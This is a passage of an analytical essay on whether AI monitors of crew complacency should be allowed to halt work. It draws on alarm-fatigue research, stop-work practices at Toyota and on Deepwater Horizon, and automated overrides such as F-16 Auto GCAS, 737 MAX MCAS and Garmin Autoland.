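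One alert is too few to judge a system by, and the cameras may have missed people on the list. But if nobody on a watchlist walks past, any alert must be false. A monitor watching an excellent crew would be in a similar position, because it would have few real problems to detect. Dietterich most wants monitors in high-reliability organisations. If their crews are as vigilant as their reputation suggests, a larger share of alarms would be false there than anywhere else.

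### The price of stopping

Even a true alarm doesn't justify every response. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is right, *q* the chance that the complacency leads to a loss, and *L* the size of that loss. If work continues, the expected loss from complacency is p × q × L. Halting costs *C* and prevents a share *r* of such losses, so it is better than doing nothing when

p × q × r × L > C.

Here *q* should include only the risk that complacency adds, because an attentive crew can have accidents too.

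Suppose p is 0.154, as in the control room, and one complacent window in 1,000 leads to a loss of 100 million dollars. If halting prevents half of such losses, each halt saves an expected 7,700 dollars. That would pay for a prompt to the operator or an hour of a second reviewer's time, but not for a stop that costs 50,000 dollars. The next table gives results under different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Expected saving from a halt | Worth 50,000 dollars? |
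|---|---|---|
| None | $7,700 | No |
| Halting prevents every such loss | $15,400 | No |
| A second, independent signal agrees | $38,300 | No |
| The monitor is never wrong | $50,000 | Breaks even |
| The possible loss is $1 billion | $77,000 | Yes |
| One complacent window in 100 leads to a loss | $77,000 | Yes |
| A second signal agrees and the loss is $200 million | $76,600 | Yes |

With these figures, a perfect monitor would only break even, so better detection alone wouldn't make halting worthwhile. The stakes and timing matter more. An alarm that justifies only a prompt on a quiet night could justify a halt just before the crew takes a dangerous, irreversible step.

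The rule compares halting with doing nothing, but an employer has other choices. Suppose a second reviewer costs 500 dollars and prevents 30 per cent of losses. If the possible loss is a billion dollars, the reviewer saves an expected 46,200 dollars, for a net gain of 45,700. The halt saves an expected 77,000 but costs 50,000, for a net gain of 27,000. So the employer should call the reviewer, even though halting is also better than doing nothing. The halt is the better choice only when the possible loss exceeds about 1.6 billion dollars. This is the economic case for a graded response, with actions ranging from a private prompt to a full stop.

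The cost of halting must include any danger the halt creates. If stopping the plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a 100-million-dollar accident, that adds 10,000 dollars to C, which is more than the 7,700 dollars the halt was expected to save.

### Nurses and a thousand alarms a shift

Hospitals have much more experience than control rooms with frequent alarms that need no action. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026) cites research in which 85 to 99 per cent of intensive care alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and a report that staff may be exposed to up to 1,000 alarms in a shift.

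Other figures are very different. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites research that found about 40 alarms an hour for each patient, of which 71 per cent were valid and 15 per cent false, and a study in which only 17 per cent of alarms properly identified a change in the patient or a problem with a machine. Some of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. A patient's oxygen level may fall, setting off a valid alarm, then recover within seconds without treatment. Similarly, an AI monitor could correctly detect that an operator had stopped looking at her screen, but the alarm would be of little use if she had already looked back.

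In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), nurses responded effectively to 42 per cent of alarms, meaning they checked the alarm and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. They silenced, ignored or switched off the others without investigating, or responded late. Effective responses rose from 39 to 47 per cent after the researchers introduced a manual. If the control-room crew also responded effectively to 42 per cent of alarms, it would do so for only about 18 of the 48 complacent windows, although its monitor had flagged 43.

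False alarms are probably only part of the reason for the poor response. Most of the alarms in that study came during morning shifts, when nurses were also busy with procedures, doctors' rounds and visitors. But earlier research cited in the paper found that the number of false and nuisance alarms helps determine how quickly staff respond. False alerts had a similar effect on the police operators at the Champions League final, who became bored and frustrated and lost confidence in the system. Their morale improved after a higher threshold and the new algorithm reduced the false alerts.

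Frequent alarms may also wear people out. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* (2026), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout, based on only a few studies. The correlation doesn't show which causes the other, since exhausted nurses may find the same alarms harder to bear. If alarms do contribute to burnout, a monitor meant to detect fatigue could add to it by raising three alarms a shift.

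Adjusting alarms to the patient seems to help. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), a review, describes research in which training that included individual alarm settings reduced false alarms and alarm fatigue. It also notes that nurses often keep the default settings. An employer could similarly tune a team monitor to each operator, but would have to be careful about letting operators change their own settings, because a complacent operator could turn the alarms off.

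A monitor that could halt work would avoid the problem of ignored alarms, since work would stop whether or not the crew believed the alarm. But if it halted at every alarm in the control-room example, it would stop the plant 281 times in 100 shifts, and 238 of those would be false halts, meaning that the crew was sound. At $50,000 each, the 281 halts would cost $14 million and save an expected $2.2 million. The crew would have good reason to find a way round such a monitor, and designers of automatic crash-avoidance systems for fighter aircraft try hard to avoid needless interventions for the same reason.

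### Numbers that nobody has

All the control-room inputs are invented, so they can't show that a real alarm would be right 15 per cent of the time or that halting a real plant would waste money. Dietterich gives no figures for these inputs, and none of the detection studies discussed earlier measured how often a working crew is complacent.

An employer could obtain some of the figures by running the monitor without letting it alert anyone and having independent reviewers assess both flagged and unflagged periods. The reviewers would have to be very accurate, because an error of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can more than halve the estimate of how often the crew is complacent. In the example, the monitor flags 5.85 per cent of all windows. If the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, the crew is complacent 1 per cent of the time. If the false-alarm rate is 5.5 per cent, the crew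 is complacent only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

Records of past shutdowns would give a reasonable estimate of what a halt costs. It is much harder to estimate how often complacency leads to a loss, or how many of those losses a halt would prevent, because a plant may have no major accidents to study. The plant's history can at least rule out some guesses. In the example, 48 complacent windows in 100 shifts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, would produce a 100-million-dollar loss about every two years at a plant running three shifts a day, and few plants with that record would stay open. If such losses happen once in 20 years, the chance per window is about 1 in 10,000, and the expected saving from a halt falls from 7,700 dollars to about 770. NASA's managers and engineers differed a thousandfold over the risk of losing a shuttle. A disagreement that large about *q* would matter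 far more to the decision than any likely improvement in the monitor.

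## What happens when every worker has the right to stop work?

Several hazardous industries let any worker stop the job immediately, without first calculating whether the halt is worthwhile. In the 2019 version of his proposal, published by AIhub, Dietterich argued by analogy that AI systems should have the same right. The analogy holds only if an AI system would meet the conditions that make the right useful when people have it. Those conditions are easiest to see by comparing workplaces where people use the right constantly with workplaces where they hardly use it.

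### The flight deck

Rochlin and colleagues found that on American aircraft carriers, the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations when something is wrong, without asking a superior. Events move too fast for a request to go up the chain of command. Officers may review or criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

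The people who hold this right know the routine very well. For each landing, crews set the arresting gear, the machinery that catches the plane, to match the plane's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening as they do this. Experienced listeners let most of the chatter pass but react almost instantly to anything out of place.

Rochlin and colleagues do not report how often sailors stopped operations, or how often they should have but didn't. Naval rank can still keep people quiet. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced into a Japanese training ship, killing nine people. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) notes in its newsletter that the sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required them to.

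### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord when they find a problem, but the consultant Mark Graban explains in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) that a pull usually doesn't stop the line. It lights a lamp that calls the team leader, who has about 5 to 30 seconds to help the worker fix the problem before the current work cycle ends. If they fix it in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. If they don't, the line stops at the end of the cycle, when nobody is halfway through a task. Even then, only one segment stops at first, because buffers of up to about ten minutes' work keep the others going.

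Sources differ on how often workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pull the cord. Schifferes (2007), in the BBC report *The triumph of lean production*, gives 2,000 pulls a week. Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, gives 5,000 a day, a figure taken from the plant's own virtual tour. The two figures may be counts of different things or refer to different years, but both are far higher than the two pulls a week that Schifferes reports at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan.

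Ford had installed the cords, so something else explained the difference. Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Graban heard a more specific account from Jeffrey Liker, who writes about Toyota's methods. Ford had created team leaders to answer the pulls, but its finance department compared the plant with one that had none, and the role disappeared, according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026). This account is second-hand, but it fits the way the cord works. Toyota has about one team leader for every eight workers, according to Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), and if nobody comes to help, pulling the cord only delays the line.

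A monitor could use the same arrangement. Toyota can handle thousands of pulls because most take only a few seconds of a leader's time. A visit from a colleague would also be brief enough to justify even if most of the monitor's alarms were false, as in the control-room example. But the visitor would have to come from outside the crew if the alarm concerned the supervisor, whereas at Toyota the person who answers the call is not normally the problem.

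### Deepwater Horizon

Oil and construction companies often have "stop-work authority" policies, under which anyone may halt a job that looks unsafe. Roads & Bridges' *Stopping Work is a Leadership Skill* recommends that road workers stop, secure the area and only then tell a supervisor, because having to ask permission weakens the authority.

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, required every employee to interrupt an operation when necessary to prevent an incident. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas entered the Macondo well, reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 workers. A federal report found several reasons why someone could have stopped work that day, but, as Petroleum News quotes it, "no individual on the Deepwater Horizon did so on April 20". The Journalist's Resource quotes the federal offshore regulator's 2011 finding that the crew's failure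 to stop after "multiple hazards and warnings" contributed to the blowout, as did BP's decisions to save money or time.

Stopping would have been expensive. Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* says the rig was six weeks overdue to leave the well and that such a rig could cost up to a million dollars a day. But the crew may also have failed to see the danger, and the right to stop work doesn't help people who think all is well. Official testimony in the Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* describes the flow into the well as undetected, and Petroleum News reports that Transocean staff had questioned whether the crew could identify hazards independently.

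The accident therefore looks like a good case for Dietterich's monitor, especially as the federal report, according to PBS, mentioned "overall complacency" aboard, but the investigators reached that judgement after the explosion. The clearest missed chance to act was the gas alarms. According to gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*, officers received 20 at the highest level without telling the engine room to begin an emergency shutdown. An automatic shutdown triggered by gas could have acted on the same alarms without assessing the crew's state of mind, though it would have had its own risk, because the engines powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well.

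One disaster can't show how often stop-work authority fails. If someone halts a job and the well stays quiet, nobody holds an inquiry.

### Why people carry on, and when they stop

In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) used focus groups to ask what helps and hinders workers who want to stop work. Individual willingness mattered, but so did fear of other people's reactions, job security, experience, disagreement about the risk, and support from managers and colleagues. The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) lists similar obstacles, including being new to the crew and hearing that the job has always been done this way. The trade magazine Safety+Health adds the bystander effect, in which everyone leaves it to someone else to speak up.

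Graban thinks more people stay silent because speaking up seems futile than because they are afraid. They report a problem, nothing happens, and after a few tries they stop reporting. His evidence is mostly conversations and some 60 online reviews by Ford workers, which he admits are a small and unsystematic sample.

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that stopping work was easy at a water utility they studied for three months. One of them rode with six repair crews, ten operators in all, and watched what they did when a job went badly. The operators stopped at least one job on more than half of the observed days, and those working alone handed all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew. The usual reasons were practical: the job needed a bigger crew or different equipment, would outlast the shift, or would cut off many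 customers' water around dinner time.

The crews didn't think of these as safety decisions, and nobody asked them to justify themselves. Safety checklists hardly ever led to a stop. In the one case observed, an operator realised that a job lay inside a rail corridor and asked for a railway observer. Five of the six crews said their checklists contained items that were impossible to satisfy. They saw no point in stopping over those items, because the next crew would face the same conditions.

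The study covered only one company, and a leaking pipe can usually wait for a better-equipped crew. The utility's own operators carried on when a job was urgent and no replacement was available. They were also reluctant to leave once they had dug a hole, because an open hole endangers the public. Even so, the study suggests that people stop readily when stopping is a step towards finishing the job. A monitor that halts a plant without offering another way to proceed would put the plant's crew in the same position as the operators who had no replacement.

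### What a machine would lack, and what it would not fear

The best thing about Dietterich's analogy is that a monitor has no career to protect. It would still issue a warning even if the captain outranked it or its last ten warnings had achieved nothing. On the Deepwater Horizon, the daily cost of the rig would have affected a monitor's decision only if someone had programmed the monitor to consider it.

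Managers who dislike interruptions can't intimidate an AI monitor, but they can raise its alarm threshold. Protection from reprisal would therefore have to cover the monitor's settings, which may be no easier than protecting people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, argued in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) that offshore rules protected workers too little from retaliation. ISHN, a safety magazine, reports that the board later voted three to one to withdraw its recommendations on this. CSB (2017) pointed out that the rules already gave everyone offshore the authority to stop work without fear of reprisal. The CSB also published a statement opposing the withdrawal, which argued for protecting workers who use that authority.

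People who stop work without cause also face mild social consequences. At Toyota, a lamp shows everyone which station called for help. At the utility's most remote depot, crews talked about the jobs they had handed over and knew that a colleague would have to go out again. If the consequences are too severe, nobody pulls the cord. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) argues that the embarrassment of pulling it is immediate and personal, whereas the harm from a missed defect comes later and falls on no one in particular. But mild consequences make people check again before they act. An AI monitor faces none, so only its threshold for halting work limits how readily it does so. An employer could record its halts and withdraw its authority after too many false ones, but only if someone can establish afterwards whether the crew was complacent.

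Local knowledge is harder to compare. A monitor could track more gauges than any sailor and might connect a reading in one room with a test result in another, but it could still misinterpret the data. If the first operator turns away from her console for ten minutes because an engineer has phoned about the tank, the camera footage shows what looks like inattention, although her colleagues know whom she is talking to. The water crews also knew, or could find out with one call, whether anyone else was able to take over. A monitor would need that information to assess whether a halt would achieve anything.

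A colleague who stops work can usually point to the reason. When a worker at Georgetown pulled the cord because a seatbelt would not screw in, Schifferes watched five others gather round, find the cause and fix it. Under the Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Part V*, a worker who still has reasonable grounds to think a job unsafe after others disagree can continue to refuse it, and a government inspector investigates and decides in writing. Meanwhile the employer may offer the job to someone else, who must be told of the refusal. One worker's refusal therefore doesn't stop everyone else from doing the job, whereas an AI monitor's halt would.

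Workers sometimes stop for reasons that others cannot check. Safety+Health describes workers who stop because they feel uncomfortable at a height or in a confined space, even when the employer finds the place safe. The suggested remedy is to move the worker to another task, which works because the discomfort is the worker's own. An AI monitor's stop would be about the crew, so moving the monitor elsewhere would not resolve the problem. If the monitor can provide only a score from a machine-learning program, the crew cannot check the reason for the stop.

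The reason for a stop also determines how work can resume. Toyota's line moves again once the seatbelt fits. If a monitor detects reduced attention, a rested operator can take over within minutes. If it suspects groupthink, team members can each write down their own view before work continues. Automation complacency takes longer to rule out, because a reliable test needs many planted errors. Nobody could correct a supervisor's hubris during a shift, so a halt would last until a superior removed the supervisor or overruled the monitor.

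### Hazards and colleagues

Machines have long been able to stop work too. NUMMI, a Californian car plant run jointly by General Motors and Toyota, used the same Japanese word, *jidoka*, for equipment stopping itself under abnormal conditions and for workers pulling a cord to stop the line. In both cases, a fault in the work triggers the stop. The 2019 version of the proposal extends this practice to faults that take more intelligence to recognise.

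The 2018 version needs a different precedent, because its trigger is a judgement about people. Workers do sometimes stop because of a person's condition. Operators at the water utility said that colleagues had stopped when they were tired and had not been punished for it, but those colleagues were reporting their own condition. Workers also stop one another for breaking safety rules, but that is a judgement about a colleague's actions, not his humility. Junior employees are not expected under any of these arrangements to halt operations because the boss seems over-confident.

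## What do machines that already overrule people show?

Machines already take control away from people in nuclear plants, trains, cars and aircraft. Most act on a process trigger, which is a measurement of the operation itself, such as the pressure in a reactor or an aircraft's path towards a hill. A few act on a person trigger, which is an inference about whoever is in charge, for example that a train driver has passed out. Dietterich's 2018 proposal needs a much more ambitious person trigger than those in use, which mostly detect people who are asleep, unconscious or not watching the road.

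### Reactors that shut themselves down

A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as pressure, coolant flow and the rate of the nuclear reaction. If one of these passes a fixed limit, the system trips the reactor by dropping control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. Nobody on shift has to agree, and the system has no information about whether the crew is alert.

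A common design uses four sensors for each quantity and trips when any two pass the limit. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly showing a danger, and the same chance of missing a real one. If the sensors fail independently, at least two will wrongly show a danger about 1 time in 1,700, causing a false trip. At least three will miss a real danger about 1 time in 250,000, causing a missed trip. Voting reduces both kinds of error because engineers can install four gauges that measure the same pressure independently. Four programs looking for complacency in the same video would share many of their mistakes, so voting would help much less.

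A reactor still needs cooling after a trip because its fuel keeps producing heat. At Three Mile Island, the reactor tripped automatically within seconds of the first fault, and emergency pumps later started automatically. The operators then cut their flow because they believed the system held too much water, and the core partly melted. The automatic halt worked, but it could not correct the operators' misunderstanding of the plant's condition.

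### The fighter that pulls itself up

About 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to Air Force Magazine. Often the pilot is disoriented or has passed out because a tight turn drained blood from the brain. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control just before such a crash becomes unavoidable. It works in six steps.

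1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the height of the terrain.
2. In flight, the navigation system locates the jet on the map, and the software builds a profile of the highest ground ahead.
3. The software continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre at that moment.
4. As the danger grows, two arrowheads move towards each other on the pilot's display, and a warning sounds.
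5. If the escape path is about to touch the ground profile and the pilot has not acted, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls up at 5 G, or five times the force of gravity.
6. Once the jet is on a safe path, the system returns control to the pilot.

The third step makes the system usable in a fighter. A pilot attacking a target dives towards the ground on purpose, so software that reacted to every dive would interrupt him constantly. Auto GCAS reacts only when he is about to run out of room to avoid the ground.

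None of the steps requires any judgement about the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 G in 2016. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. The jet was less than four seconds from the ground when the system, which had not detected that he was unconscious, rolled it upright and made it climb. The instructor couldn't tell whether the student had woken up or the machine had taken over until they watched the cockpit recording.

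Engineers had tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that six earlier warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* concluded that any further large fall in accidents would require systems that also take control.

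This is good evidence that letting a machine overrule people can save lives where advice has failed. It applies most clearly when a person has a second or less to act, or cannot act at all. A supervisor who has stopped checking a slowly draining tank can hear a warning and has time to respond, so his employer would have less reason to let the system halt operations without warning him first.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

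Shapiro lists the system's three requirements in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, so it may not exceed the limits of the jet or the pilot, or endanger either. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapons delivery, combat manoeuvres or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

The designers of Auto GCAS put preventing crashes last in their order of priorities because the warnings had failed. A system that pulled up earlier would prevent a few more crashes while it was on, but pilots would have more reason to turn it off. The designers accepted that Auto GCAS would not prevent every crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says it can prevent 98 per cent of such accidents.

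To find out when a takeover would annoy pilots, the engineers had them fly at the ground from many angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Burns reported that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is too little for a pilot to recover unaided. By then, almost any pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would already have pulled up, so the system makes few false takeovers. Complacency may be harder to detect from behaviour, because a complacent crew may act the same way all night as a crew that is sensibly saving effort.

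Engineers could also test the system by aiming a real jet at the ground. According to Shapiro, they recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. The 3/n rule used earlier for the shuttle puts the failure rate below about 1 in 550, at least in conditions like those of the tests. Each test had a clear result, because the jet either cleared the ground by the required margin or did not. Engineers could not test a hubris monitor this way, because nobody could stage that many cases of hubris and get an equally clear result from each.

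The laboratory's latest official figure is that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch repeated those numbers when she announced a contract to fit the system to Israel's F-16s. Both counts come from developers, and each "save" depends on a judgement that the jet would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to accept for the unconscious student. It is less certain for the first pilot saved, who was awake and helped by pulling up at 7 G, although Burns said that the system had acted at the last possible second.

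A working version of Auto GCAS existed in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because a study of accident data seemed to count against it. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the data and found that the study had not related accidents to hours flown. Once he had the flying hours, he concluded that most fighter deaths occurred because a pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated, and that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft. A similar analysis of complacency would need the number of hours that crews spend complacent without an accident, which flying logs do not record.

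Even a well-tested manoeuvre can be wrong in a different situation. According to Air Force Magazine, pulling up to avoid a hill can take a jet into the path of another aircraft. A second system, for avoiding other aircraft, therefore has nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down, and engineers had to make sure that it would not steer a jet into the ground. By 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory had combined the ground-avoidance and aircraft-avoidance systems, but the combined system still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft. Perrow warned that safety devices can interact in this way, though here the engineers anticipated the interaction and dealt with it.

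### Why test pilots came to trust it

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it saves lives only if they are willing to leave it on. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what had shaped their trust in the system. The main factor was that the system avoided false alarms. Pilots wanted it to take over late enough not to interrupt them, and then to recover forcefully, using much of the jet's capability.

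It also helped that the pilots had seen the system work reliably in tests, that the arrowheads let them anticipate a takeover, and that the manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training. An employer could copy some of this for a team monitor by letting crews see it operate and showing them when it is close to raising an alarm. But a crew that can see how close it is to being flagged for groupthink could stage just enough disagreement to prevent the alarm.

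Lyons and colleagues also warn of too much trust. A pilot who believes the system will always save him may fly more aggressively, and could use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground he can go. The device could therefore create a different kind of complacency from the one it protects against. The interviews can't show how often this happens. They covered only test pilots, who knew the system far better than most squadron pilots would. Several of the researchers also worked for organisations that helped develop or test it.

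### When the machine was wrong and kept going

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a process trigger can also be deadly. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a sensor falsely indicated such an angle soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it up, and MCAS pushed it down again. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

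Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so it could not detect that they disagreed. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so he had no reason to know it existed. The Ethiopian crew had received information about it after the first crash and cut power to the motors MCAS controlled. They then couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air on the tail, so they restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

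Auto GCAS and MCAS both take control based on a calculation about the aircraft's path through the air, but a wrong calculation was more dangerous with MCAS. When Auto GCAS pulls up by mistake, the aircraft climbs briefly and the pilot then regains control. A mistaken push by MCAS sent the aircraft towards the ground and could recur until it crashed. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, acts only once for each event and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull, which brings it much closer to meeting the F-16's first requirement.

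Halting a plant on faulty evidence would normally do less damage than putting an aircraft into a dive. But if the crew restarted the plant and the team monitor halted it again for the same reason, they would face the Lion Air captain's problem of repeatedly countering a machine that acts on the same faulty evidence. They could not use a second gauge to disprove an over-confidence score, and disputing the score might look like more over-confidence.

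### Sleeping drivers

Railways have used person triggers for generations. A dead man's pedal applies the brakes if the driver's foot releases it. A vigilance device turns on a light at intervals, often of about a minute, then sounds a buzzer, and brakes the train unless the driver presses a button or moves a control. The device is a simple test of whether someone is there and able to respond, and a driver can learn to pass it almost without thinking.

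In January 2003, a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The train had a pedal designed to detect when a driver was incapacitated, but the weight of his legs appears to have held it down. The guard had an emergency brake and the authority to use it, but did not. The train left the rails at high speed, and the driver and six passengers died. Checking the train's speed against the limit for the curve could have revealed the danger without any information about the driver's condition.

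Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. At 50 kilometres an hour or faster, the system must warn a driver who has looked away from the road for more than about 3.5 seconds. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers 117 metres in that time. At lower speeds, the driver can look away for longer before the warning. Because the system measures where the driver is looking, it can detect her reading a phone in her lap but not staring straight ahead while thinking about something else. The rule requires only a warning. A distracted driver can respond by looking up, but given what happened with the F-16's six warning systems, a warning may do little for a driver who is unconscious.

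Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings of new cars, uses its 2026 protocol to reward cars that can bring themselves to a controlled stop when the driver doesn't respond. These cars typically sound a warning, then jolt the brakes, then turn on the hazard lights and slow down. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but continuing at full speed with an unconscious driver is usually worse.

These steps give the car more evidence and the driver more time. If she is awake, she can prove it in a second by moving the wheel, and the car continues. It stops only if she fails to react to several increasingly unpleasant signals. The car's first inference can therefore be weak, because the driver can correct it with almost no effort. A crew accused of complacency can't disprove it so quickly. The programming study found that people can check busily and still miss the fault, so a burst of activity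 would prove little.

### An announcement of incapacitated pilots

In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the accident inspired Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, to develop Emergency Autoland. The system chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A passenger or pilot can start it with a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot doesn't touch the controls for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure.

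Autoland's first emergency use outside testing was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The system engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and began broadcasting on the radio. Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* quotes a message that gave the aircraft's position, reported "pilot incapacitation" and announced a landing in 19 minutes.

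Both pilots were conscious. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They could not take over part of the flying and leave the rest to Autoland. They monitored the system, ready to resume control, and it landed the aircraft safely. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the system engaged automatically and the crew let it continue, although the headline suggests that the pilots switched it on.

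This account of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer, not from an official report. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* includes a statement from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said it was collecting information to determine whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, which is less than the headline implies. The board's statement was copied to the Italian forum thread *La prima volta dell'Autoland*.

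Autoland correctly detected a loss of cabin pressure, but it broadcast that the crew was incapacitated when they were not. Loss of pressure often does incapacitate a crew, so descending and landing was a sensible response, but the message presented a likely consequence as a fact. The airport's controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. The pilots spoke on the emergency frequency, but one of them said it was the only one they could use. Someone else on the radio said they could not switch frequencies without cancelling Autoland. A message that the cabin had lost pressure and the crew's condition was unknown would have been true, and would have led the controller to take much the same precautions.

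The mistaken inference mattered more for the system's safety case. Phil Straub, an executive at Garmin, told The Air Current that regulators had accepted lower reliability from Autoland than an airliner's automatic landing system needs because an aircraft with no working crew would probably crash without Autoland. The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. It gives conscious pilots little information about supervising the system, such as the fact that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. Regulators' main reason for accepting the lower standard did not apply with two capable pilots aboard, though the pilots could legally depart from the rules in an emergency.

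It can make sense to start Autoland on uncertain evidence that the crew is unconscious. If, to use invented numbers, Autoland crashes once in 1,000 emergency landings, a healthy crew once in 100,000, and an unconscious crew every time, then Autoland is safer whenever the chance that the crew is unconscious is more than about 1 in 1,000. The system could be wrong about the pilots in the great majority of cases and still save lives overall, especially since healthy pilots can switch it off.

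Complacency lacks this extreme imbalance. In the earlier control-room example, a complacent crew had no loss in 999 of every 1,000 ten-minute windows. When a state so rarely leads to a loss, a monitor has to be right much more often before a disruptive intervention is worthwhile.

### Which conditions carry over

The table compares four possible triggers with the conditions that helped these systems succeed. The entries for a sleeping operator assume that a camera can see her eyes.

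| Condition | Jet about to hit the ground | Sleeping operator | Automation complacency | Groupthink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments can measure the trigger | Yes | Mostly, from closed eyes and no response | Only against an audited standard for how often to check | No agreed measure |
| A sound crew rarely sets it off | Yes | Yes | No, because good operators may also check seldom | No, because clear evidence also produces quick agreement |
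| Engineers can stage it for testing | Yes | Yes, with tired volunteers | Partly, with planted errors | Only in artificial groups |
| A warning may be useless | Yes, if the pilot is unconscious | Yes, if it fails to wake her | Rarely | Rarely |
| The person can quickly prove the machine wrong | By pulling up | By answering | No | No |
| The response removes the danger | Yes, for that dive | Yes, if a colleague takes over | Only while work is stopped | Only while work is stopped |

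A sleeping operator meets most of the conditions, so an employer could reasonably give a machine some power to act, provided the operation has a safe way to stop or someone else to run it. Severe inattention may also qualify. The case is much weaker for automation complacency and weakest for groupthink, where even experts with a full transcript may disagree about whether it occurred. Better detection would not solve the difficulty in the last row. Auto GCAS can return control once an F-16 is climbing because the hill is no longer in the way, but a monitor that halts a plant because of groupthink would return control to the same people, who would resume the same discussion.

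The employer can guard against many hazards without judging the crew. An additional level sensor that stops the process when the tank falls below a set mark would respond to a leak whether the crew was complacent, over-confident or unanimous, much as Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft out of a dive whatever has happened to the pilot. This works only for dangers that someone has foreseen and can measure. At Three Mile Island, no instrument directly showed the water level in the reactor core, and the operators misjudged it from other readings. A monitor that detected when a crew was fixed on one explanation would be most valuable in that kind of emergency, but it would also have the least evidence for judging whether the explanation was right.

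## What are the risks of giving a machine authority to halt, and how far can design limit them?

A monitor that can stop a plant can also cause an accident by stopping it at the wrong moment. That risk depends partly on how much the monitor can do without human approval, which engineers rate on a standard scale.

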